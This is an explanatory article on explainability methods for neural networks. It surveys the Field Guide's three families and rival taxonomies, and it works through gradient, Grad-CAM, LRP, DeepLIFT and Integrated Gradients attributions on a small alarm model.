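# Field guides to explainability methods: visualisation, distillation and intrinsic approaches

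## What a guide to explainability methods is, and what its reader needs to know

A field guide to explainability methods is a survey for people who have a neural network and need to explain what it does. It groups the techniques, describes how each one works and what data it suits, and covers ways of checking the results. The best known is *Explainable Deep Learning: A Field Guide for the Uninitiated* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022), or Field Guide for short. The Field Guide opens with a hypothetical hospital where a network predicts whether a patient has a terminal illness. The doctor and the patient will both want to know the reasons for the prediction, but the network's output doesn't include them.

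### A trained network is a function

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. It consists of layers, and its parameters, or weights, determine which output each input produces. In the standard design, which artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes, each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes each sum through a nonlinear activation function. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear activation, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function, and its coefficients would already be a fair explanation of it.

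A lecture from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) includes a small network with one input, four hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output) and two outputs. Each hidden unit needs a constant and one weight, and each output needs a constant and four weights, so eighteen numbers specify the network. Networks in practical use often have millions, as Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) point out in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, and nobody can work out in advance how the parts will interact. This is why people call such a network a black box. Its owner can usually print every weight, but that doesn't help anyone understand how the network behaves.

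Training sets the network's weights. A program runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are close to the labels. The weights are then fixed, and most explanation methods start from the resulting function, which anyone with access can run on any input, including inputs that were not in the training data.

The parts of the input are its features: the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review, the columns of a table. At the other end, a network that sorts images into classes first computes a score for every class, also called a logit. A final step, softmax, turns the scores S into probabilities that add up to 1:

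P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The difference between a class's score and its probability matters for explanations because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.67. Lowering the second score from 1 to −1 raises that probability to about 0.84, although the first class's own score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images to show what a network associates with a class. They worked with scores because an image can raise the probability of "dog" merely by looking less like the other classes. When they also tried probabilities, the images were less clear.

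The last piece of mathematics is the gradient, a list with one slope for each feature. Each slope gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. If the slope for a pixel is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by roughly 0.005. For an image I close to a given image I₀, Simonyan and colleagues write this as

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

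so that near I₀ the complicated function behaves like a linear one with coefficients w. How near is a matter of luck, since the formula carries no information about what happens further off.

Training uses gradients too, and newcomers easily confuse the two uses. During training the slopes are those of the error with respect to the weights, and the weights move. For an explanation the slopes are those of the output with respect to the input, and the weights do not move. (The Field Guide has a sentence that places the gradient signals of these methods "during network training". A reader should not take it literally, because the usual procedure computes them on a finished network.)

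### Why good accuracy leaves the question open

A network can score perfectly on its training data without having found a rule, so a high score doesn't make it unnecessary to ask how the network reaches its answers. The Field Guide summarises a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues kept the network and its training settings the same but replaced the labels or the pixels with random ones. The networks still fitted the training examples perfectly, even when the labels were random and there was no rule to find.

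Practitioners guard against that by measuring accuracy on test examples held back from training, and in Zhang's experiment test performance did fall as the randomness grew. But test accuracy can fail to reveal that a network relies on a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the real task. Test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so the signal may predict the label there too, and a network that uses it then scores as well as one that does not.

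In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report a mild case in which their method for scoring pixels marked the leaf as well as the insect in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. If every test photograph showed a butterfly on a leaf, accuracy could be equally high whether the network used the wings, the leaf or both. Telling these possibilities apart would require photographs of butterflies elsewhere, such as on a windowsill. Ras and colleagues make the general point in their 2018 chapter that a network's inferences rest on correlations rather than causes, and that video collected to train a self-driving car in one place may not carry over to another.

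### What counts as an explanation

The Field Guide defines explanation by its use rather than philosophically. Any information that helps a person understand why a model decides as it does, and tell others, counts as an explanation. Some explanations give insight into training, which helps an engineer decide whether to collect more labelled data or choose another model. Most explain predictions, usually in terms of the input. Their form tends to depend on the type of data. An image is often explained with a heatmap that colours the regions that mattered, a text with highlighted words, and a table perhaps with rules about which combinations of values lead to which output.

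This definition is practical, but it requires only that the information help somebody, and information can seem helpful while being wrong about the network. The guide's account of trust has the same problem. It says a rationale should be easy to interpret, relate to the user, connect with the context or the user's earlier experience, and reflect the user's own intermediate thinking. These criteria all concern how well the rationale suits the user, so a made-up story could meet every one of them.

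The most important distinction in the subject is between faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Suppose a heatmap on a chest X-ray highlights the lung. It is plausible, because doctors look at lungs. But if the network used a mark in the corner of the film, the heatmap is unfaithful, and it is worse than no heatmap because it removes a justified suspicion. Conversely, a heatmap that highlights the corner looks like a fault in the method but may accurately reflect a fault in the network. The Field Guide returns to this distinction when it discusses evaluation, and notes that the main obstacle is that in most cases nobody has the true explanation to compare with.

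In their 2018 chapter, Ras and colleagues define fidelity as agreement with the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, and call it arguably the most important property an explanation can have. Fidelity in this sense is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because two functions can agree on every input anyone tries and still compute their outputs differently.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post hoc method explains a network after training, without changing it. The alternative is to design or train the network to produce an explanation along with its output. Engineers can then inspect explanations during training, but the network is harder to train and often needs special data. Someone who receives a finished network from elsewhere may only be able to use post hoc methods.

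Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction or its surroundings, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. Simonyan and colleagues produced two explanations of a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For a local explanation, they computed the gradient for one photograph and drew it as a map of the pixels with the most influence on the class score. They also started from a blank image and altered its pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, which gave a strange composite picture of the class as the network represents it. This picture is closer to a global explanation because it isn't tied to any one photograph, although one picture per class is far from a full account of the network.

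The right scope depends on who needs the explanation. A person whose loan application was rejected wants a local explanation. The bank's engineer, who has to decide whether to release the model, needs to know how it will behave on future applications. Local explanations are easier to get right, because a simple rule can be accurate for cases similar to one applicant's but wrong about the model as a whole. Ras and colleagues therefore rate local rules as more faithful than global ones.

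### The Field Guide and its predecessor

The Field Guide is by Gabriëlle Ras and Marcel van Gerven of the Donders Institute at Radboud University in Nijmegen, Ning Xie of Amazon, and Derek Doran of Tenet3, a company in Dayton, Ohio. They posted a preprint in April 2020 and a revision in September 2021. The final version came out in January 2022 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, volume 73, pages 329 to 396.

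Its categories grew out of the 2018 chapter, which Ras and van Gerven wrote with Pim Haselager, also of the Donders Institute. They divided the methods into rule extraction, which approximates a network's decisions with readable rules; attribution, which measures how much each component matters; and intrinsic methods. In 2018, "intrinsic" covered changes to a network's design that made other explanations clearer, and Ras and colleagues remarked that such methods explain nothing by themselves. By 2022, the term covered networks that produce their own explanations.

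The chapter also distinguishes more carefully than its successor between the people who need explanations. It separates experts, who build or modify networks, from lay users, whom it divides further. For a self-driving car, lay users include the buyer, the pedestrian whom the cameras record, and the insurer who has to estimate the risk. The chapter's authors concluded that existing methods served experts, and they knew of none made for lay people. They also worried about bias in the data and unfair outcomes, which explanation methods could not directly resolve.

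The Field Guide is for researchers and practitioners who are new to the field, and its comparison of methods assumes expert users, although the guide opens with a doctor and a patient. It groups methods into three families. Visualisation methods mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Distillation methods train a simpler, readable model to imitate the network, then use that model to explain the network. Intrinsic methods use a network designed or trained to give an explanation along with its output.

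Descriptions of these methods, including lookup tables that match them to data and network types, fill 32 of the 52 pages before the references. Another five pages cover evaluation. The rest covers related research (how networks learn, how to debug them, how attackers fool them, how to make them fair), designing explanations for particular users, and open problems. The authors chose methods that practitioners often use or that later work builds on, and acknowledge that they could not cover everything. The table entries date from 2008 to 2020, so the tables are best used as a guide to foundational work.

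The Field Guide advises first checking whether another algorithm could do the same job as a deep network. It cites the use of facial recognition by US federal law enforcement agencies when studies had shown the technology to be markedly less accurate for people who were not white or not male. The advice takes up only a few sentences, but it is important because someone who can solve the problem with a short decision tree can read the tree and doesn't need a second model to explain it.

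### The alarm model

A very small network makes it possible to compare methods by hand. Two warning signs feed one alarm. The strength of the first sign is x1 and that of the second is x2, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and the alarm level is

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + 2·x2)

The second sign counts double, and the level cannot go above 1. A value of 0.3 on the first sign alone sets the alarm to 0.3, and the same value on the second alone sets it to 0.6. The formula is a tiny neural network, because min(1, s) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). One hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − x1 − 2·x2), and the output is 1 minus that. Sundararajan and colleagues use a version with a single input to show a weakness of gradients. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses one with two inputs of equal weight. Doubling the second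 weight makes the two signs no longer interchangeable.

| First sign x1 | Second sign x2 | x1 + 2·x2 | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row, where both signs are fully present and the alarm is at 1. Either sign alone would have given the same output.

The model also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to how a model works. Suppose the two signs always appear together or not at all in the training and test records, so that only the first and last rows occur. On those rows, the alarm model gives the same outputs as a device wired only to the first sign or one wired only to the second, and all three have perfect accuracy. If we disconnect the first sign while the second is present, the device wired only to the first stops sounding, but the other two continue.

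Saying how much a sign mattered requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they implicitly compare what happened with a situation where the cause was absent. For a network, this situation is the baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. An attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output, relative to the baseline. For the alarm, the natural baseline is (0, 0), where neither sign is present and the level is 0.

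The alarm rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at (1, 1). How much of that rise is due to each of the two signs?

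## Sorting a method into one of the three families

The answer depends on the method, and practitioners have dozens to choose from. The Field Guide groups them by how they arrive at an explanation. Its definitions come down to three questions, which work best in this order:

1. Did somebody build or train the network to explain itself? If so, the method is intrinsic.
2. If not, does the method train a readable imitation of the network, called a surrogate? If so, it is a distillation method.
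3. If not, does it mark the influential parts of the input directly? If so, it is a visualisation method.

The order matters because all three families can produce heatmaps. Somebody who starts from the picture will file nearly everything under visualisation.

### The subgroups

Visualisation methods use either backpropagation or perturbation. Backpropagation methods pass a signal, either the gradient or another measure of relevance, from the output back through the layers to the input, so they require access to the inside of the network. Perturbation methods change or remove part of the input and compare the new output with the old one. Occlusion, for example, covers part of an image with a grey patch. Perturbation methods only run the network forwards, so anyone who can submit inputs and read outputs can use them.

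Distillation methods differ in how much of the network's behaviour the surrogate has to copy. Local approximation copies the network only on inputs similar to the one in question, on the theory that the network behaves more simply in a small region than over the whole input space. Model translation copies the network across an entire dataset and may produce a decision tree, a set of rules, a graph of object parts or a finite state automaton, which is a diagram of states and the inputs that lead from one to another. The name "distillation" can mislead, because Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used it in 2015 for compressing several networks into a single network, which may be no easier to understand.

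Intrinsic methods use either attention or joint training. An attention mechanism computes weights that determine how much each part of the input, such as each word, contributes to later processing, and the practitioner displays those weights. In joint training, the network learns to produce an explanation as well as perform its original task. The explanation may be a sentence, a link to named concepts, or a comparison with prototypes, which are typical examples the network has learned.

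The procedures look similar on the alarm model. Backpropagation computes the slopes of the alarm level at (1, 1). Perturbation sets the first sign to 0 and recomputes the level. Local approximation fits a weighted sum of the two signs to the alarm's outputs near (1, 1), and model translation fits a short decision tree to its outputs over the whole range. An intrinsic method would require an engineer to replace the alarm, perhaps with one that learns to identify the responsible sign as well as set the level. Training that model would require examples in which somebody has already labelled the responsible sign, and it isn't obvious what the label for (1, 1) should be.

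### Hard cases

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods that different people classify differently. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the features. Most users see one score per feature from either method, and both methods hide parts of the input and run the network again, much as occlusion does. But Ras and colleagues put them under local approximation because the scores are the coefficients of a surrogate model.

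Other authors disagree about where LIME and SHAP belong. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, concede that both could count as perturbation methods but keep them under distillation because they use a separate model. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) classifies LIME as a perturbation method. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, list LIME under both headings. They put SHAP with the backpropagation methods in their text but under local approximation in a table.

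The Field Guide's choice seems right for LIME, because LIME has a surrogate whose fidelity one can measure, and an occlusion map has nothing comparable. The case for SHAP is weaker. With only two features, as in the alarm model, one can calculate the SHAP scores exactly from four outputs, without fitting anything. The linear model then only records the scores, and the method looks like perturbation with a rule for combining the outputs. The Field Guide also argues that one LIME surrogate can serve for a set of similar inputs, whereas occlusion needs a new heatmap for each image. That may be true of tables, but it is doubtful for photographs, where LIME's features are usually segments of one particular picture.

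Activation maximisation is awkward for another reason. It searches for the input X that most excites a chosen unit of the network:

X* = arg max_X a_{i,j}(X, θ)

Here a_{i,j} is the activation of unit i in layer j, and θ stands for the weights, which stay fixed while a program adjusts X step by step along the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues applied the same idea to a class score to generate their class pictures. Ras and colleagues file the method under backpropagation because it uses gradients. But it explains a unit and starts without any given input whose parts it could mark, and they acknowledge that it does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions. Rahman and colleagues mention this kind of optimisation only in a closing remark, outside all their categories.

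The word "intrinsic" is hard to apply to the attention weights of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The Field Guide lists the transformer among its intrinsic methods, but the transformer's designers included attention to improve performance on tasks such as translation, so a strict answer to the first of the three questions would be no. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, makes two separate distinctions. A network is self-explainable if it includes components that directly help to explain its results; otherwise any explanation of it is post hoc. A method is intrinsic if it uses the model's own inner workings, and extrinsic if it uses external means such as gradients or a surrogate. Reading attention weights from a transformer is then both post hoc and intrinsic. This description is more accurate because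 nobody trained those weights to explain anything, and researchers dispute whether they do.

Readers should also check what an author means by "intrinsic". *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022) applies it to methods that analyse a model's weights, mostly heatmap methods, and calls LIME and SHAP "extrinsic". A gradient heatmap is therefore intrinsic in that study, extrinsic for La Rosa and a visualisation in the Field Guide. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reserves "intrinsic" for models whose decisions people can easily trace, but counts a transformer's attention weights as an intrinsic component.

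### Methods without a place

For some well-known techniques, the answer to all three questions is no. One is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. It measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs them through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The classifier provides a direction in activation space, called the concept vector. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". The Field Guide describes TCAV under "learning mechanism", a heading for research on how weights develop during training, although TCAV works on a trained network.

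The guide puts probes under model debugging. A probe is a small auxiliary model that takes the activations of one layer as input. Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers to predict the class from different layers, and the predictions were better from layers closer to the output. Although such a probe is a second, readable model, it isn't distillation, because it is trained to predict the label rather than to imitate the network. It can show that a layer contains some information, but the network may not use that information.

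A doctor might also want to know which past patients influenced the network's prediction. Koh and Liang's influence functions (2017) estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Ras and colleagues cite Koh and Liang's paper in a list of work on the influence of input features, which is a different subject. Joshi and colleagues also describe influence functions as measuring the influence of each feature.

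The Field Guide names counterfactual explanations as a type but doesn't describe a method for producing them. A counterfactual is an input as close as possible to the actual one that leads to a different output. As Rahman and colleagues explain, Wachter and colleagues search for an input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d measures the distance from the original input x, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose the alarm's operator asks what would have brought the level at (1, 1) down to 0.5. If the distance is the sum of the changes to the two signs, the nearest such input is (0.5, 0), with the second sign gone and the first at half strength. A pair of scores, one per sign, would not tell the operator this.

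Newer research on the inside of networks is also hard to place in the three families. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations rather than the whole network's input-output behaviour, and its units also need interpreting, so it falls outside the three families, as concept vectors and probes do. Circuit analysis, a part of mechanistic interpretability, traces which internal components work together to produce a behaviour. A few methods in the guide come close to this. For example, prediction difference analysis, a perturbation method, can also change a middle layer's activations and measure the effect later in the network. *A Survey on Interpretability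 in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses the label "intervention" for methods that manipulate internal representations and observe how predictions change, and much circuit analysis would fit under it.

These omissions now cover a large part of the field. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to answer 20 fixed questions about each. By this count, 31% of the papers dealt with concepts (including sparse autoencoders), 19% with mechanistic interpretability, 18% with feature attribution and heatmaps, and 2% with the influence of training data.

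The categories overlap, so between 31% and 50% of the papers cover concepts, mechanistic interpretability or both. Some of these papers may still fit the Field Guide's scheme, since a network that learns named concepts during training would count as joint training. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the one-point gap between mechanistic interpretability and attribution is too small to be meaningful. Practice differs from research, as about seven in ten of the practitioners and researchers surveyed for the same paper used feature attribution.

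The guide's age explains why it lacks sparse autoencoders, but not why it lacks TCAV, influence functions and Wachter's counterfactuals, which had all appeared by 2018.

### Other ways of sorting

Researchers have proposed many ways to classify explainability methods. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) reviews such classifications, and *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) combines those of earlier surveys into one. The usual alternatives to the three families sort methods by scope, by access to the model or by form of output. The table places some typical methods under each.

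| Method | Family in the Field Guide | Scope | Access needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | Visualisation | Local | Gradients | Feature scores |
| Occlusion | Visualisation | Local | Inputs and outputs | Feature scores |
| LIME | Distillation | Local | Inputs and outputs | Feature scores |
| Attention weights | Intrinsic | Local | Internal values | Feature scores |
| Surrogate decision tree | Distillation | Global | Inputs and outputs | Rules |
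| Activation maximisation | Visualisation | Global | Gradients | Generated input |
| TCAV | None (related topic) | Global | Activations and gradients | Score per concept |
| Counterfactual | None | Local | Often inputs and outputs | Altered input |

Sorting methods by scope makes it easy to find one for a rejected loan applicant or for an engineer who has to approve the whole model. However, the boundary between local and global methods is not strict. SHAP explains one prediction at a time, but Ras and colleagues point out that running it on many inputs gives a global picture of the model.

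Sorting methods by the access they need is the quickest approach for someone who can reach a model only through a web service, since it rules out methods that rely on gradients or attention. The guide includes this information, but in the last column of its lookup tables, where "model agnostic" marks methods that work on any kind of model.

Sorting by output suits a designer who knows what the user wants to see. La Rosa has four such groups: feature attributions, learned features, examples and counterfactuals. Activation maximisation belongs with the learned features, which show what a component of the network has learned to recognise. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) separates methods that highlight image regions from those that explain through examples, concepts or language, and has a further group for analyses of the network's internal representations.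 The weakness of sorting by output is that it groups together methods that can go wrong in different ways. The methods in the first four rows of the table all produce feature scores, but they compute them differently. A surrogate may fit badly, for instance, and an image with a grey patch may resemble nothing in the training data. The Field Guide's families keep such methods apart, which makes it easier to see what needs checking.

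*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) sorts methods by whether they explain an individual prediction, the model's internal mechanics or the influence of the data. This scheme covers everything the guide omits, but it puts gradients, occlusion and LIME in one group. Some surveys combine several criteria. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Linardatos and colleagues use four: whether the method works on any model, what data it suits, what purpose it serves, and its scope. Readers can use these criteria like filters in a catalogue, which is probably the best arrangement for someone who already knows what each method does.

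### Later surveys that use the three families

The three families soon appeared in more specialised work. Joshi and colleagues, who review networks that combine images, text and other kinds of data, use all three with the same six subgroups. They also distinguish explanations by whether they enter before, during or after the building of the model. Schmidt's master's thesis, *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), uses explanation methods in training to help networks cope with images from unfamiliar sources. It keeps the three families but drops joint training as a heading, so text explanations, concepts and prototypes are at the same level as attention.

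*Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of methods for satellite and other remote-sensing data, has distillation and intrinsic families but calls its first family feature attribution instead of visualisation. This name is better because it describes what the method computes, not how people display the result. The review also has a fourth family, contrastive examples.

Rahman and colleagues, who examined more than 300 studies that apply explanation methods to brain imaging, made the most thorough revision. They say the Field Guide was the main inspiration for their classification. They add counterfactuals and influence functions as further branches, although they knew of no brain-imaging study that had used influence functions. Under intrinsic methods they add modular transparency, for networks whose parts remain black boxes but exchange information in a way that people can follow. They also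 divide backpropagation methods into those that use the ordinary gradient and those that change the rules by which the signal travels back through the network.

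## Drawing a heatmap from the network's gradients

In every backpropagation method, the user picks a network, an input and one output to explain, usually the score of a class. A program runs the network forwards on the input, stores the values of the units, and passes a signal from the chosen output back through the layers to give each feature a score. The methods differ mainly in how they handle the signal at the nonlinear steps.

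All of this happens on a network that has already been trained, despite the Field Guide's phrase "during network training". For example, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) applied its method to a fifteen-layer image network that came already trained with a software package.

### The plain gradient

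The simplest heatmap uses the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues set each pixel of their map to the largest absolute slope, |∂S_c/∂x_i|, among the three colour channels. This needs one forward and one backward pass, and the user chooses only the class. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the score a lot, but that pixel did not necessarily help to produce the score. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it often preferable because it accounts for the sign and strength of the input.

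Both versions fail on the alarm model. At (1, 1) the sum x1 + 2·x2 is 3, above the level of 1 at which the alarm stops rising. A slight change in x1 or x2 doesn't affect the output, so both slopes are 0 and the scores are (0, 0), even though the alarm is at its maximum. This is called the saturation problem. A feature can have a large effect on the output and still have a slope of 0 because the output has levelled off.

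The scores can also jump. At (0.33, 0.33) the alarm level is 0.99, and gradient × input divides it sensibly into (0.33, 0.66). At (0.34, 0.34) the level reaches 1 and both scores drop to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a similar jump at the threshold of a single ReLU.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Like activation maximisation, deconvolution uses a backward signal to study a unit rather than to explain a prediction, but it starts from a real photograph instead of generating an image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied it to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position.

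To see what activates one feature map, the program keeps that map's values and runs the layers in reverse. Pooling is difficult to reverse because it keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the program records the position of each maximum on the forward pass and puts the value back there on the reverse pass. The result is a picture of the pattern that activated the map, which engineers can use to decide how to change the network's design.

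Deconvolution lets only positive signals pass backwards through a ReLU. Guided backpropagation, a later method, also requires that the ReLU was on during the forward pass. Both can miss evidence against an output. For example, in the ReLU form of the alarm, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − 2·x2), the hidden unit has a weight of −1 in the output, so the backward signal reaching it is negative and both methods discard it. They give (0, 0) even at (0.1, 0.1), where the slopes are 1 and 2.

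### Grad-CAM

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture for either animal. Their own method, Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, has a coarser resolution but separates the classes. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network and keep the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer.
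2. Compute the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every map, and average the slopes over each map's Z cells. The average is the map's weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij
3. Add up the weighted maps and replace negative totals with zero: L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k)
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and lay it on top.

Suppose only two maps are active for the class "cat". One has the value 4 in its top left cell and a weight of 0.5, and the other has the value 3 in its bottom right cell and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right. After the ReLU, the heatmap shows only the top left, so the user can't see that something at the bottom right counted against "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted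 more than the target class.

The main choice is which layer to use. Units in deep layers respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects, and the last convolutional layer is the deepest that still preserves positions. In VGG-16, a standard image network, this layer's maps have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell represents a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Earlier layers can give finer maps, but in tests on another type of network, those maps were much worse at distinguishing classes.

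The user also chooses which output to explain, and it need not be the network's actual answer. The researchers asked a network that answered questions about pictures what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks with a particular arrangement of final layers. Modifying VGG-16 to work with CAM and retraining it raised its classification error by about three percentage points, whereas Grad-CAM requires no changes or retraining. In a test of how well heatmaps locate objects, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient on the same network. This result is useful for finding objects, but it is weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful to the network, because a network may rely on the background, and an accurate heatmap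 would then miss the object.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value instead of its slope and divides that value among the units of each earlier layer in turn. If unit i has the value x_i and is connected to unit j with weight w_ij, it contributes z_ij = x_i·w_ij to the sum z_j that unit j receives. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues divides the relevance R_j of unit j in proportion to these contributions:

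R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j)·R_j

A unit that supplied two thirds of a sum receives two thirds of that sum's relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the share assigned to constants in the network.

We can apply this to the alarm by treating it as a single unit with the activation min(1, z), where z = x1 + 2·x2. At (1, 1), the first sign contributes 1 and the second contributes 2, so z = 3. The output is min(1, 3) = 1, so the scores are (1/3, 2/3).

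The answer depends on how the network is written. In the ReLU form, the hidden unit is off at (1, 1), so the output is just the constant 1. The constant absorbs all the relevance, and the signs get (0, 0). Bach and colleagues allow users to redistribute what a constant absorbs, and an equal split at both layers would give (1/4, 3/4). The basic rule fails here because, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes, it corresponds to gradient × input, which has the saturation problem.

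The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to stabilise it, but this loses some relevance. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that add to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so the heatmap contains no evidence against the class. Practitioners often mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the ε-rule for the final classification layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers.

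The Field Guide says that users of LRP must also supply a root, an input at which the output is zero, and warns that finding one can be expensive or impossible. This is not true of the common rules. Bach and colleagues state that LRP needs no second point besides the input. The difficulty belongs to plain Taylor decomposition, which approximates the whole network by a linear function at a root x̃ and scores each feature as

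R_i = ∂f/∂x_i(x̃)·(x_i − x̃_i)

Finding the nearest root of a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) avoid this search by decomposing one unit at a time, using rules that each give a formula for the unit's root. The user chooses a rule and, for one of the rules, also supplies the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Different roots lead to different heatmaps, as the guide says, but the choice of rule determines the root.

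The rule for dividing relevance has to suit the values the inputs can take. The w²-rule is for inputs that can take any value, and it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. For the single-unit alarm, it gives scores of (1/5, 4/5) at both (1, 1) and (1, 0), even though the second sign is absent at (1, 0). The z⁺-rule is for inputs that cannot be negative. It gives (1/3, 2/3) at (1, 1) and assigns all the relevance to the first sign at (1, 0).

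Montavon and colleagues compared these approaches on a small network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Heatmaps of squared gradients placed considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. Plain Taylor decomposition marked the right digit but lost much of the total relevance. The unit-by-unit rules preserved the total, but their heatmaps were somewhat blurred.

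### DeepLIFT

Deep Learning Important FeaTures (DeepLIFT), the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, deals with saturation by comparing two runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on a baseline. For every unit, it records the difference between the two runs. It then replaces the slope with a multiplier, the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. Under the Rescale rule, a ReLU whose input changes by Δx and whose output changes by Δy has the multiplier

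m = Δy / Δx

Multipliers combine across layers as slopes do, so one backward pass is enough. A feature's score is its overall multiplier times its difference from the baseline.

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input to the alarm's hidden unit falls from 1 to −2, a change of −3. The unit's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the multiplier is 1/3, even though the unit's slope at (1, 1) is zero. The weight from the hidden unit to the alarm is −1, and the weights from the signs to the hidden unit are −1 and −2. Multiplying along each route gives (−1)·(1/3)·(−1) = 1/3 for the first sign and (−2)·(1/3)·(−1) = 2/3 for the second.

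The user has to choose the baseline, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest first asking what to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, which matches the background. For DNA sequences, where a string of zeros would have no biological meaning, they used the typical frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the scores over several shuffled versions of the sequence.

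### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, keeps the ordinary gradient but measures it at many points. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For the alarm, the points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (α, α), and the sum of the weighted signs is 3α. Over the first third of the line, the sum is below 1 and the slopes are 1 and 2. Over the remaining two thirds, the alarm is saturated and the slopes are 0. The average slopes are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, which are also the scores because each sign changes by 1.

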